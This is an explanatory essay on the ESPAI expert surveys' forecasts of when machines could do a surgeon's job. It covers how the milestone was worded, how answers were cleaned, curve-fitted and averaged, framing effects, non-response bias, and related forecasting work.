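# Surgery and Other Professional Work as Milestones for Judging When AI Matches Human Experts

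## What does it mean to forecast when AI will match a surgeon?

In May and June 2016, 352 researchers in machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from data, took a survey about when machines would be able to do various kinds of human work. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) turned the answers into a date for each kind. The dates were 2027 for driving a truck, 2049 for writing a bestselling book and 2053 for working as a surgeon. AI Impacts, the research project that runs the survey, says in its *FAQ* that the paper was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017, the year before it appeared in a journal.

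On average, the researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2053 it would be possible for machines to do a surgeon's work better and more cheaply than surgeons do. They did not mean that surgeons would be out of work in 2053, and they did not expect anything in particular to happen that year. Nearly every part of the forecast depends on a definition, and some of the definitions are more unusual than they seem.

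The 2016 survey was the first in a series called the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). The organisers wrote to 1,634 people who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 21% replied. The second round, in summer 2022, went to recent authors at the same two conferences and drew 738 respondents. In October 2023 the organisers expanded the survey to six conferences and journals, and 2,778 researchers took part, as Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the organisers sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, of which 1,580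 remained after they removed people invited by mistake. The questions have stayed almost identical throughout the series.

### What the year stands for

A forecast of when AI will match a surgeon gives the probability that it will have done so by each future year. For example, a respondent might give a 10% chance that machines will be able to do a surgeon's job within fifteen years, a 50% chance within forty, and a 90% chance within a hundred. Those are three points on a curve that rises over time. Grace and colleagues fitted such a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average curve for surgery reaches 50% in 2053.

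So the forecast treats a date after 2053 as just as likely as one before it. But a single year doesn't show how widely the probability is spread on either side. For example, when the same survey asked about machines that can do every task, the researchers' average forecast gave a 50% chance within 45 years, by 2061, but also a 10% chance within nine years, by 2025.

The forecast gives AI a 50% chance of outperforming surgeons by 2053, but the paper's abstract makes that year sound like a deadline with the phrase "predict AI will outperform humans." The forecast would not be proven wrong if a machine surpassed surgeons in 2040 or if none had done so by 2060, because one event is little evidence about a 50% forecast. Finding out whether the forecasters tend to be early or late requires many such forecasts and a record of what happened to each.

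The probabilities are the opinions of people who build AI systems, not results calculated from a model of surgical robotics. Katja Grace, who leads the series, writes in the AI Impacts FAQ that there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable and that readers should treat them as rough estimates.

### Tasks and occupations

A milestone is a described achievement whose date forecasters try to estimate. The ESPAI milestones include both tasks and occupations, and surgery is a good example of how greatly the two can differ.

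A task is one piece of work with a result. When a surgeon ties a suture, for example, an onlooker can check that the wound edges meet and the knot holds. An occupation, such as being a surgeon, is all the tasks and responsibilities that one worker carries. A surgeon decides whether to operate, explains the risks to the patient, changes the plan when the anatomy doesn't match the scan, notices a complication on the ward two days later, and answers for the outcome. A machine that ties flawless sutures may be no closer to doing most of this work.

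The survey's 2023 round listed 39 tasks. Some require manual work, such as folding laundry, assembling a LEGO set, or installing the wiring in a house, but none is a surgical task such as suturing. The researchers gave dates for the surgeon's job as a whole but not for any step of an operation, so their answers don't show which part of the work they thought would hold the machines back.

The survey also describes tasks in more detail than occupations. The laundry task requires folding "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee", and the running task requires a two-legged robot to beat the fastest human runners over five kilometres of city streets. For surgery, respondents saw only the word "Surgeon" in a list. The survey did not specify the kind of surgeon, or whether the machine had to beat an average one or the best one alive. A respondent who pictured routine cataract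 operations was in effect answering a different question from one who pictured emergency surgery after a car crash, but their answers went into the same average.

The two categories also overlap. One of the "tasks" is to come up with and prove, routinely and without help, theorems that top mathematics journals would publish, which is a large part of a research mathematician's job. In their paper on the 2022 and 2023 rounds, Grace and colleagues caution that differences in format between the task and occupation questions may have influenced the answers.

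### The wording of the surgeon question

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) defines an occupation as "fully automatable" once "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were told to "Ignore aspects of occupations for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as "being accepted as a jury member", and to "Think feasibility, not adoption." They then gave estimates for four "present-day occupations": truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher.

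The milestone requires an unaided machine, so a robot whose instruments follow the hands of a surgeon at a console does not count, however good it is. Presumably, neither does one that operates alone but needs a surgeon nearby to take over if something goes wrong. It is less clear whether the machine can have help from anaesthetists and nurses, as human surgeons do. The sensible reading is that the machine replaces the surgeon and the rest of the team stays. But someone who took "unaided" literally would have imagined an operating theatre with no staff, which is much harder to build, and would probably have given a later date.

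To reach the survey's milestone, a machine must do a surgeon's work both better and more cheaply. A machine that equals a good surgeon at half the price falls short, and so does one that gets better results at twice the price. In ordinary speech both would "match" a surgeon, so the survey's bar is higher than the word suggests. Grace and colleagues are themselves a little loose about this. Their question about jobs asked for machines that do better, but the caption to their 2016 timeline describes the milestones as achieving or surpassing professional performance.

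The cost half is hard to pin down because whether a surgical machine is cheaper than a surgeon may depend on how many hospitals use it. Suppose the machine costs a billion dollars to develop. That adds a thousand dollars to each operation if the cost is spread over a million operations, but a million dollars to each if it is spread over a thousand. But respondents had just read that they should ignore adoption, and most of them probably assumed wide use without thinking about it.

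AI Impacts asked respondents to set aside advantages that come only from being human, such as eligibility for a jury, which no improvement in machines will change. In surgery, this would cover a patient's preference for a human surgeon simply because the surgeon is human. It would not obviously cover calming a frightened patient before an operation, which is a skill a machine might or might not acquire. Respondents had to draw this line for themselves. Wherever they drew it, the exclusion makes the milestone easier to reach, because the machine does not have to be accepted by people who would refuse any machine.

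A forecast of when AI will match a surgeon concerns feasibility, meaning whether someone could build a system to do the work, even if nobody builds, approves or uses it. It therefore leaves out licensing, liability, hospital budgets and public trust. The milestone could be reached while human surgeons still perform every operation, so the date is not a forecast about surgeons' employment. Feasibility is hard to separate from adoption in practice, though, because finding out whether a machine is better than surgeons requires letting it operate on many patients, which already takes permission from a regulator and a hospital.

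The phrase "present-day" also means that the comparison is with the job as it was when the respondent filled in the form. Surgery may have changed a lot by 2053. Drugs may have replaced some operations, and surgeons may perform new ones.

### A tighter definition for tasks

For the narrow tasks, AI Impacts used a stricter definition of feasibility. A task is "feasible" if one of the best-resourced laboratories "could implement it in less than a year if they chose to". Respondents were to ignore whether any laboratory would choose to. This definition specifies who builds the system and how long they may take, which the surgeon question does not.

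The difference could shift an answer by years. Suppose researchers have solved every scientific problem in the way of a robot surgeon by 2045, but building and testing the machine would take another six years. Under the task definition, the machine becomes feasible in about 2050, when less than a year of work remains. Under the occupation wording, one respondent could reasonably say 2045, because the machine could be built by then, and another could say 2051, when it would exist.

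The task definition is more lenient about cost, however. It has no general requirement that the machine be cheaper than a person, and each task has its own standard. A robot that folded shirts as well and as fast as a shop assistant would pass even if each shirt cost a thousand dollars to fold.

### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts also asked two broader questions, one about all tasks and one about all occupations. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when, for any occupation, someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than people. In the later rounds, both definitions come with the same two instructions as the surgeon question, about jury members and feasibility.

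Grace and colleagues deliberately made these standards demanding. They started from an earlier survey in which HLMI meant a machine able to do most human professions "at least as well as a typical human", which allowed surgery to be an exception. They changed "most" to "every", so a respondent who expects robot surgeons late has to expect HLMI and FAOL at least as late.

Survey respondents expect full automation of labor (FAOL) decades after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), although in principle the two are nearly the same event. An occupation is either a large task or a collection of smaller ones, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, or nearly every job. In the 2023 round, the 50% year was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, and Grace and colleagues found a gap of more than sixty years in each of the first three surveys. The gap was only slightly smaller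 in the December 2024 answers, for which Portfolio gives 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know why respondents gave much later dates for FAOL than for HLMI. Respondents may not see tasks and occupations as so closely connected. The questions also differed in other ways. The HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", and the FAOL question did not. Respondents who dated FAOL had also first dated the four named jobs and an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about those jobs first could plausibly have made the automation of all work seem further off, but we cannot tell from the surveys whether it did. Because the surgeon question belongs to the occupation set, the same researchers might well have given an earlier year if AI Impacts had asked them about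 the tasks of surgery instead of the job.

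## Why do surveys ask about surgeons and other specific work?

A few weeks before the first ESPAI round opened, Grace (2016) asked readers of the AI Impacts blog to suggest tasks that AI could not do yet but might do before it surpassed people at everything. She wanted tasks from across the subfields of AI, some nearly within reach and others very hard. They should relate to large changes in the world, as replacing all drivers would, and be close enough to existing projects that researchers could think about them easily. A five-kilometre race on two legs met this last condition, but an interpretive dance-off did not, because winning one would take a broader mixture of skills.

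Surgery is a poor choice by that condition, since a surgeon needs a broader mix of skills than any dancer. The case for asking about whole occupations has to rest on other reasons. Several appear in the surveys and the older work behind them, some better than others.

### Jobs are easier to picture than "human-level AI"

Early polls asked about intelligence in general. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists when computers would show intelligence "at adult human level". *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes this poll and several later ones. Two people who expect the same machines can still disagree about when those machines reach human level. In a poll at a 2009 conference, 21 people gave a 50% chance that a machine could pass a school exam for nine-year-olds by 2030, pass the Turing test (holding a conversation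 well enough to be taken for a person) by 2040, and do Nobel-quality research by 2045. Someone could reasonably call any of these "human-level".

The philosophers Müller and Bostrom surveyed 549 people in 2012 and 2013 and got 170 replies. They avoided the phrase "human-level" because they found it elusive and expected it to put some experts off. Instead they defined high-level machine intelligence by work, as the ability to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", a wording that Grace and colleagues later made stricter. This helped, but one expert still replied that they did not know what a "typical human" was. Müller and Bostrom later regretted leaving "most" vague. It could mean most of the professions on a list, or the professions that most working people do. A few occupations employ a great many people, so a machine could do the jobs that most people have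 and still be unable to do most of the professions on the list.

Naming a single occupation avoids the problem with "most" and gives respondents something definite to imagine. But respondents can imagine a job without knowing what it involves, and few machine-learning researchers have spent much time in an operating theatre.

### Nilsson's employment test

The idea of measuring machine intelligence by jobs is older than these surveys. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, suggested replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". In a passage that appears in the Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, he wrote that to pass it "AI programs must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans". Progress would be "the fraction of these jobs that can be acceptably performed by machines". He gave a sample of 22 jobs from an American employment listing, including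 dishwasher, roofer's helper, paralegal, geographer and retail salesperson, but not surgeon. Nilsson expected some colleagues to protest that nobody would ever automate all those jobs. He replied by asking what they thought human-level AI meant, since "humans do all of those things".

The employment test improves on the Turing test by allowing partial credit. It also uses work that employers already know how to judge. Nilsson later refined the test, and *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California research group, reproduces his refinement. He argued that many of today's jobs will disappear anyway, as making buggy whips did, so "we can test whether or not we have the capability to automate them". AI Impacts put much the same condition on its surgeon question by telling respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. However, Grace and colleagues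 do not cite Nilsson.

MIRI suggested making the test concrete by listing important jobs and having machines take the vocational exam for each. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, warns that this can mislead, because examiners design such tests to compare people or to judge whether a person is fit for a job. An exam for surgeons can leave out skills that every human candidate already has, such as recognising a hand from an odd angle, and a machine might lack those skills.

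Concrete milestones also call for care because machines may reach them without general intelligence. In 1976 the statistician I. J. Good thought that a chess program of grandmaster strength would bring machines "within an ace" of ultra-intelligence. As MIRI points out, machines had beaten the best human players by the late 1990s, and general intelligence still seemed decades away. Winning at chess is easy to picture, but engineers found a way to do it that did not carry over to much else. A whole occupation would be harder to master with such narrow methods because it combines many kinds of work. Engineers might still manage it by changing the conditions of the job, as Google did when it mapped roads in fine detail before sending its driverless cars down them.

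### Some milestones come due soon

It will be a long time before anyone can check a forecast for 2053, but respondents in 2016 thought that 20 of the survey's 32 narrow tasks were at least as likely as not to be feasible within ten years. Grace and colleagues wrote that such milestones would provide "ground-truth evidence about the reliability of individual experts". This requires tasks worded so that someone can check them later, and AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* describes the survey's list as "relatively well specified".

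Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) used the same idea more directly in *Forecasting Transformative AI*. Their 2018 survey of people at AI conferences included four "calibration questions" about events that could happen within about three years. Two were about self-driving cars. Another, asked at one of the two survey locations, was whether OpenAI would beat a professional team at the video game Dota 2.

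Checking forecasters' accuracy is a good reason to include near-term tasks, but it works better for groups than for individuals. Between 24 and 52 people answered each task question in the 2016 survey, but each of them got only four such questions, which is far too few to distinguish a good forecaster from a lucky one.

It is also unclear whether people who forecast these tasks accurately would do as well on surgery. Someone who correctly predicted when AI would win at poker or Angry Birds has shown some ability to judge progress in software. Only three of the 32 tasks (folding laundry, assembling LEGO and running the race) require a machine to move itself or other objects in the physical world. Those three are the most relevant to a robot surgeon, but none involves operating on a living body.

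### Occupations provide a check on wording

In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, Grace explains that the organisers asked about human-level AI in three ways to reduce the effect of any one wording. Some respondents got the question directly. Others were first asked about surgeons and other specific occupations, partly to lead them to the question about human-level AI. The third method extrapolated from each respondent's estimate of how far their own subfield had come.

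Forecasts differed greatly depending on how the question was asked. When respondents were asked for the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within twenty years, the median answer was 10%. When they were asked about particular jobs first and then about the automation of all occupations, it was 0.01%. Among people who gave years instead of probabilities, the median date for a 50% chance was 40 years away for HLMI and 90 years away for the automation of all occupations.

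The check therefore showed that the answers were very sensitive to how the organisers asked. It could not show why, but one of the explanations Grace and colleagues later suggested is directly relevant to surgery. Respondents may think of physical manipulation when they imagine automating an occupation, but not when they imagine automating a task. If so, a list that starts with truck drivers and surgeons would probably strengthen that tendency.

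AI Impacts warns that the date for the job of "math researcher" should be later than the date for the narrower task of "math research", even though the two sound alike. The same caution applies to comparing surgeons with bestselling novels, because the survey's date for surgeons came from a question about a job and its date for the novel from a question about a task.

### Dates for real jobs are useful to policymakers

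Grace and colleagues begin their 2017 paper with policy. They write that self-driving vehicles might replace millions of driving jobs and would require new infrastructure, better vehicle security and changes to the law. A transport ministry can plan for these changes with a forecast date for AI truck driving, but not with one for "human-level AI".

Long lead times are also a problem in surgery. A student who starts medical school in 2026 may still be operating in the 2060s, so anyone deciding how many surgeons to train would like to know whether machines will be able to do the work in 2035 or in 2080. However, the milestone leaves out approval and adoption, so it gives planners only the earliest date at which machines could replace surgeons.

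The planner would also want to know about the stages before the milestone. A machine that could do half of all operations would change how many surgeons a hospital needs, even though it would be nowhere near doing a surgeon's whole job. Gruetzemacher and colleagues make this point about lawyers, so they asked what share of all paid human tasks AI could feasibly do. The median answer was 21.5% for 2018, when the survey was run, and 60% for 2028. This question avoids having to choose particular jobs, but nobody has a list of every task that people are paid to do, so it will be very hard to say in 2028 whether the 60% was right.

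### Why surgery in particular?

Grace and colleagues don't explain why they chose surgeons, truck drivers, retail salespeople and AI researchers, either in the 2017 paper or on AI Impacts' longer page about the survey. The four jobs are useful together because they are difficult in different ways.

Surgeons handle soft tissue that stretches, bleeds and varies from one patient to the next. They have to recognise structures that fat or blood may hide, and decide how to proceed when they aren't sure what lies underneath. If something tears, they have to repair it at once, and they answer for the result. A machine could be excellent at one of these tasks and still be far from able to do the whole job.

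Truck driving also combines perception with physical control. But a truck is rigid, roads follow standards, and a driver who runs into trouble can usually pull over, while a surgeon can't stop when an artery is bleeding in an open abdomen. Retail selling depends more on conversation and on working out what a customer wants, and most mistakes do little harm. AI researchers do nearly all their work on a computer, so their job tests reasoning with hardly any handling of objects. It is also the only one of the four jobs whose automation could speed up the automation of the others.

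Comparing surgeons with AI researchers is especially useful because two views of what is hard to automate predict different orders. Respondents in 2016 expected the AI researcher's job to be the last of the four to be automated, well after the surgeon's. Erdil's argument in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025) suggests the opposite order. He thinks humans have very efficient built-in methods for perceiving and moving but much less efficient ones for scientific reasoning, so machines should overtake us more easily in science than in manual skill. If he is right, machines will be able to do AI research before they can do surgery. Forecasting a single date for "human-level AI" could not help settle which comes first.

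### Scoring occupations by their features

In 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, at Oxford, scored 702 American occupations for risk of automation based on what each involves, rather than asking anyone for dates. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) describes their method. At a workshop, a small group of economists and machine-learning researchers labelled 70 occupations they felt confident about as either at risk of automation within two decades or not. They labelled 37 as at risk. Frey and Osborne then trained a program on these labels and on features of each job from a US government database, and used it to score all 702 occupations. They concluded that 47% of American employment was at risk.

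They also named three barriers to automation: complex perception or manipulation, creativity, and social intelligence. They scored physicians and surgeons together and gave them a very low probability of automation, as expected, since surgery requires difficult manipulation and both jobs involve dealing with frightened people. An advantage of this method over ESPAI is that the score comes with an explanation.

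Frey and Osborne's score measures how closely a job resembles the ones that the workshop labelled "at risk", so it doesn't necessarily conflict with the 2016 survey, in which the median respondent who gave probabilities put a 20% chance on surgeons being automatable within twenty years. The score can be no better than the labels. Walsh notes that 94% of the training occupations that the program put at risk did carry that label, but that nobody can check the labels themselves without a list of the occupations *actually* at risk, which doesn't exist.

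Erdil's more basic objection is to Frey and Osborne's assumption that a programmer must write rules for every contingency, which implied that computers would do best where someone could specify the problem and measure success. Over the following decade, deep learning produced systems that do many things for which nobody wrote rules. This weakens the argument for surgeons' low score, because handling tissue is a skill that can't practically be written down as rules, but it doesn't show that a machine can learn that skill.

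In early 2017 Walsh gave the same 70 occupations to much larger groups. On average, 101 robotics experts put 29.0 of them at risk, 200 AI experts put 31.1, and non-experts, who were readers of an article on *The Conversation*, put 36.5. The readers' median was 37, the same number as in the original workshop, but the article had told them about Frey and Osborne's study before inviting them to take part, which makes the match less impressive. Still, the experts' lower averages go against the idea that people who work on AI are unusually quick to declare other people's jobs obsolete. Walsh also asked when there would be a 50% chance of HLMI, as Müller and Bostrom define it. The median answers were 2061 and 2065 for the two expert groups and 2039 for the readers.

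### Did AI Impacts ask the wrong people?

The obvious complaint about the surgeon question is that AI researchers know very little about surgery. One result from the 2023 survey makes this more worrying. Respondents to the occupation questions also had to name a job they thought would be among the last to be automated, and they most often chose work like their own. Computer and mathematical work received 91 answers, followed by science with 77 and healthcare practitioners with 56.

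They may be right, but people also tend to notice the difficulties in work they know well and see only the most visible part of other people's work. From outside, surgery can look like careful cutting and sewing. If respondents pictured it that way, the dates they predicted are probably too early.

The reply is that surgeons know equally little about progress in AI. Predicting when AI will match surgeons requires knowing both what the job demands and how fast machines are improving, and surgeons are experts only on the first. They would naturally judge by the robots in their own hospitals, which people steer by hand, and Erdil warns against this kind of extrapolation from current machines. Surgeons also have an interest in the answer, as do people whose careers depend on AI succeeding. Grace and colleagues accept that their respondents are not expert forecasters, and claim only that the respondents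 are "among the best-positioned to make informative educated guesses".

Robotics researchers know more than most about the physical side of the problem. In Walsh's survey, they differed little from the AI experts, which is mildly reassuring. The gap between 29.0 and 31.1 occupations was not statistically significant. But those are totals over 70 jobs, so the two groups could still disagree about surgeons.

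AI Impacts has sent every round of ESPAI to AI researchers, so the series has no answers from surgeons to compare with theirs. A better survey would probably ask surgeons to list what a machine must be able to do, including the parts that outsiders overlook, and ask AI and robotics researchers to estimate a date for each.

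## How were the forecasts collected and combined?

Each researcher who got the surgeon question in 2023 answered it with three numbers. The organisers combined hundreds of these answers into a single date in several steps. Some of their choices hardly matter, but others can move a date by decades.

### One respondent's route to the surgeon question

Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 researchers who published at six venues, including NeurIPS, in 2022. They found email addresses for 20,066 of them and sent invitations in October 2023. They offered $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, after a pilot in which people replied substantially more often when paid. They described the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress".

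The survey software randomly gave each researcher either the direct question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) or the set of questions about occupations, so most respondents never saw the surgeon question. The published analysis uses 1,714 people's answers about HLMI and 774 people's answers about the automation of all occupations. The software also picked one of two framings for each researcher, with equal chances, and used it for every question about dates. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents saw a probability and gave a number of years, while in the fixed-years framing they saw a number of years and gave a probability.

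On the 2022 AI Impacts form, "Surgeon" is the second row of a grid, below "Truck driver". The table shows the three boxes in that row. The form changed very little in 2023.

| | Fixed-probabilities framing | Fixed-years framing |
|---|---|---|
| First box | Years until small chance (10%) | % chance in 10 years |
| Second box | Years until even chance (50%) | % chance in 20 years |
| Third box | Years until high chance (90%) | % chance in 50 years |

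Both forms collect the same information. Someone who would write 15, 40 and 100 years on the first would write about 5%, 20% and 65% on the second.

### Removing mistakes and recording "never"

Grace and colleagues removed 555 answers that gave a lower probability for a later date, such as 60% within 10 years and 30% within 20. Such answers are impossible because anything that happens within 10 years also happens within 20. The researchers also removed 117 answers in which the three probabilities added up to 100%, but only from people who had given falling probabilities elsewhere. These respondents had probably treated the three periods as separate alternatives and split 100% between them. Another 568 answers were incomplete and 116 lacked a usable number. In all, the researchers dropped about 8% of 17,793 answers. If someone entered a calendar year instead of a number of years, the researchers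 converted it, for example changing 2033 to 10.

Some respondents wrote "never" or "infinity" when asked for a number of years. In 2022 Grace and colleagues replaced these answers with the largest number that any other respondent gave, and in 2023 they used 100,000,000 years. They found that their results did not depend on the exact figure, since a person who expects robot surgeons in 100 million years sees no chance of them this century. Including these respondents does matter, because without them the forecast would have described only the researchers who think the milestone will happen at some point.

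### Fitting a curve to three points

One respondent gives a probability for 20 years from now, and another gives a year for a 50% chance. To average the two, the organisers need a probability from each person for every future year, so they draw a curve through each person's three points. They use a gamma distribution, which is a standard way of spreading probability over a waiting time. It gives no probability to dates before the survey, most of it to some stretch of years after, and a slowly shrinking share to very late dates. Its formula is

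$$f(t) = \frac{t^{k-1}e^{-t/\theta}}{\Gamma(k)\,\theta^{k}}, \qquad t > 0$$

where *t* is the number of years after the survey. The number *k* sets the shape of the curve, and θ stretches or squeezes it along the time axis. The average waiting time is *k* times θ. The term Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the total probability equal 1. The chance that the milestone has arrived by year *T* is the area under the curve up to that year:

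$$F(T) = \int_0^T f(t)\,dt$$

For each respondent, a program searches for the *k* and θ that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between *F* and the three answers.

A curve with only two adjustable numbers usually can't pass through three points. For the respondent who wrote 15, 40 and 100 years, a gamma curve with *k* = 2.5 and θ = 18.4 matches the first two almost exactly. But it reaches 90% after 85 years instead of 100, and about 95% by year 100.

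Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data for AI Impacts and found some much worse fits. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which cuts the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in five thousand. Part of the problem is that squared gaps give the difference between 94% and 99% the same weight as the difference between 50% and 55%. Adamczewski tried a better measure of fit, and then more flexible curves that pass through all three points. Neither changed the average much, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable. He says he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small.

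The fixed-years framing has a different problem with late milestones. If a respondent gives a surgeon's job a 0% chance of automation within 10, 20 and 50 years, any curve that stays at zero for 50 years fits perfectly. The fitting program then determines when the curve rises, because the respondent was not asked about later years.

### Averaging the curves

Once the organisers have a curve for each person, they average everyone's probabilities for each future year. These averages form the aggregate forecast, and the organisers report the year in which it reaches 50%.

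Suppose there are only three respondents. By year 25, A gives a 90% chance that machines can do a surgeon's job, B gives 60%, and C says it will never happen. The average for that year is

$$\frac{90 + 60 + 0}{3} = 50\%$$

so the aggregate date is year 25. But B, the middle respondent, reaches even odds at year 20. C has pulled the date five years later than the middle view without giving any opinion on *when* machines will do surgery, only on whether they will.

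When some respondents think a milestone is impossible, their answers delay the date at which the aggregate forecast reaches 50%. If a third of respondents say never, the other two thirds have to average 75% before the aggregate reaches 50%, and the aggregate can't rise above 67%. If half say never, everyone else has to be certain for it to reach 50%. A late date for a job alone therefore doesn't show whether most respondents expect the milestone to take a long time, or most expect it fairly soon and a minority don't expect it at all.

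A respondent who gives a probability of zero for a period affects that period's average exactly as much as one who writes "never". Among those who gave probabilities for the automation of all occupations, the median answer for the next 50 years was 10%, and at least 15% of respondents answered zero.

People who expect the milestone very soon raise the early part of the curve. If one respondent in ten is certain that machines will do surgery within ten years and the rest give it no chance, the aggregate is 10%, which nobody in the group believes. Adamczewski compared the average with the median (the middle respondent's probability in each year) for surgeons and five other milestones. In all six cases, the average started higher than the median and ended lower.

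Averaging the years would be much worse. In the fixed-probabilities group, the median forecast for a 50% chance of automating all occupations was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 years. "Never" was entered as 100 million years, so the mean can be this high even if fewer than 1% of respondents gave that answer.

Averaging probabilities is reasonable if we consider each respondent equally likely to be right. The result is the probability we should expect from a respondent picked at random. The median is better if we want to know what a typical researcher thinks. Adamczewski prefers the median, but he has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement. A third method, the geometric mean of odds, gives more weight to extreme answers. It combines forecasts of 0.1% and 10% into 1.0%, while an ordinary average gives about 5%. He couldn't use it here because so many of the fitted curves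 are practically at 0% or 100%, and a single zero can make the whole result zero.

### Years or probabilities?

The two framings gave different dates, though they should agree. In 2023, the people who gave probabilities for fixed years put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away, while the people who gave years put it 17 years away. The software had assigned the framings at random among more than 1,700 people, so it is very unlikely that one group happened to be more optimistic. Grace and colleagues found later dates from the fixed-years framing in all three surveys they had run by then.

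The same gap appears in the raw answers that Adamczewski tabulates, so curve fitting doesn't explain it either. The median respondent in the fixed-probabilities group gave 20 years for an even chance of HLMI. In the fixed-years group, the median chance was 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40 years. He found the same gap for the retail salesperson, who is in the same grid as the surgeon. About 85% of those who gave years put even odds at 2043 or earlier. The group asked for the chance by 2043 gave a median of 50%, so about half of them were at even odds or below.

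It's not clear why this happens. People asked for a number of years may choose familiar ones such as 5, 20 or 50, which were the median answers for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. People asked for the chance of something remarkable within ten years may start from zero and adjust too little. Either habit would produce the gap, and the survey results can't distinguish between them.

No one knows which framing is more accurate. Earlier surveys about HLMI had asked for years, while psychologists who study forecasting had mostly asked for probabilities. When Grace and colleagues ran the 2016 survey, they searched the psychologists' work and saw that others had noticed the same difference, but they found "no clear guidance" on which framing to trust. To find out, someone would have to ask people many questions in both framings, wait for the events, and see which framing produced more accurate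 forecasts. For surgery that could take decades, and a framing that is more accurate over three years might not be more accurate over fifty.

So the organisers combine the answers from the two framings. This is sensible if one framing produces dates that are too early and the other produces dates that are too late, because the errors partly cancel. If both produce dates that are too early, or both too late, the combined date is less accurate than the better of the two. In 2023 the combined date for HLMI was 24 years away, and it would have been about ten years later if the organisers had asked only for probabilities.

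The framing effect distorts comparisons between rounds much less, because each round used both framings. Even the later of the two HLMI dates in 2023 was 34 years away, compared with 37 years for the combined date in 2022. The shift between those rounds was therefore large enough to appear under either framing.

### Who replied, and who didn't?

The response rate was 21% in 2016, 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. Portfolio gives 10% for the December 2024 round. These rates are not unusual for surveys sent to many people. Grace and colleagues cite a review of 199 online surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but surveys sent to more than 20,000 people could expect about 10%.

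A low response rate can badly skew a survey's results, but only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. For example, if the 15% who respond give a surgeon's job an average 50% chance of automation by some year, and the other 85% would have given 40%, the true average for the field would be 41.5%, not the published 50%.

Grace and colleagues tried to limit non-response bias by paying participants and keeping the invitation vague. They also compared public information on 369 people who replied in 2023 and 589 who didn't. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person contacted, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. Most of these traits had no significant connection with the dates people gave for HLMI. But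 people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected it 11 years earlier than everyone else, so the lower response rate in Asia probably makes the aggregate date slightly too late. They made a similar comparison in the 2016 round and found only small differences.

These checks can't detect differences of opinion between people with similar recorded characteristics. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who don't worry about the risks of AI may never have opened the survey, and would have answered differently. This objection applies more to the survey's results on risk than to its forecast date for surgeons. For dates, the more relevant worry is that people who expect fast progress are more interested in the subject, and so more likely to respond. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting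 methods, lists having too many optimists about the field as a possible bias of expert surveys in general.

There is some evidence against a large bias of this kind. Only 7.6% of respondents in 2023 said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, so enthusiasts were at most a small part of the sample. Most people who started the survey also carried on, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. The question skipped most often asked how many years it would take for respondents' own job, AI researcher, to be automated, and 90% still answered it.

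According to Portfolio, the organisers of the 2024 round think the mailing list probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. The companies' staff have seen systems that nobody outside them has seen and might give earlier dates, but the survey can't show whether they would.

### How much depends on the summary?

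Adamczewski also recalculated the headline result by summarising the same answers differently from AI Impacts. His main change was to combine the answers on HLMI with those on the full automation of labor (FAOL), because he considered the two questions to describe nearly the same event. He gave the two sets of answers equal weight and used the median instead of the average.

| Summary of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
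|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, average of curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL only, average of curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL together, median of curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His rerun gives 2110 for FAOL where the published paper has 2116, which is a small discrepancy beside the others in the table.)

The 80% date of 2843 results from averaging. By 2500, most respondents' curves give full automation a probability near 100%, but a sizeable minority's still do not, which keeps the average below 80% for another three centuries. Averaging affects the 50% dates much less. When Adamczewski kept the two questions separate and used the median with his more flexible curves, he got 50% dates very similar to the published ones. Combining the questions is the main reason the headline date moves from 2047 to 2073.

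Combining the two forecasts is debatable. If respondents understood HLMI and FAOL as different events, then 2073 is a forecast of neither. Adamczewski replies that most readers will remember only one number, and that offering two lets people choose between them. Of the 20 academic works he checked that cited the 2023 survey, six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both dates, and 13 gave neither.

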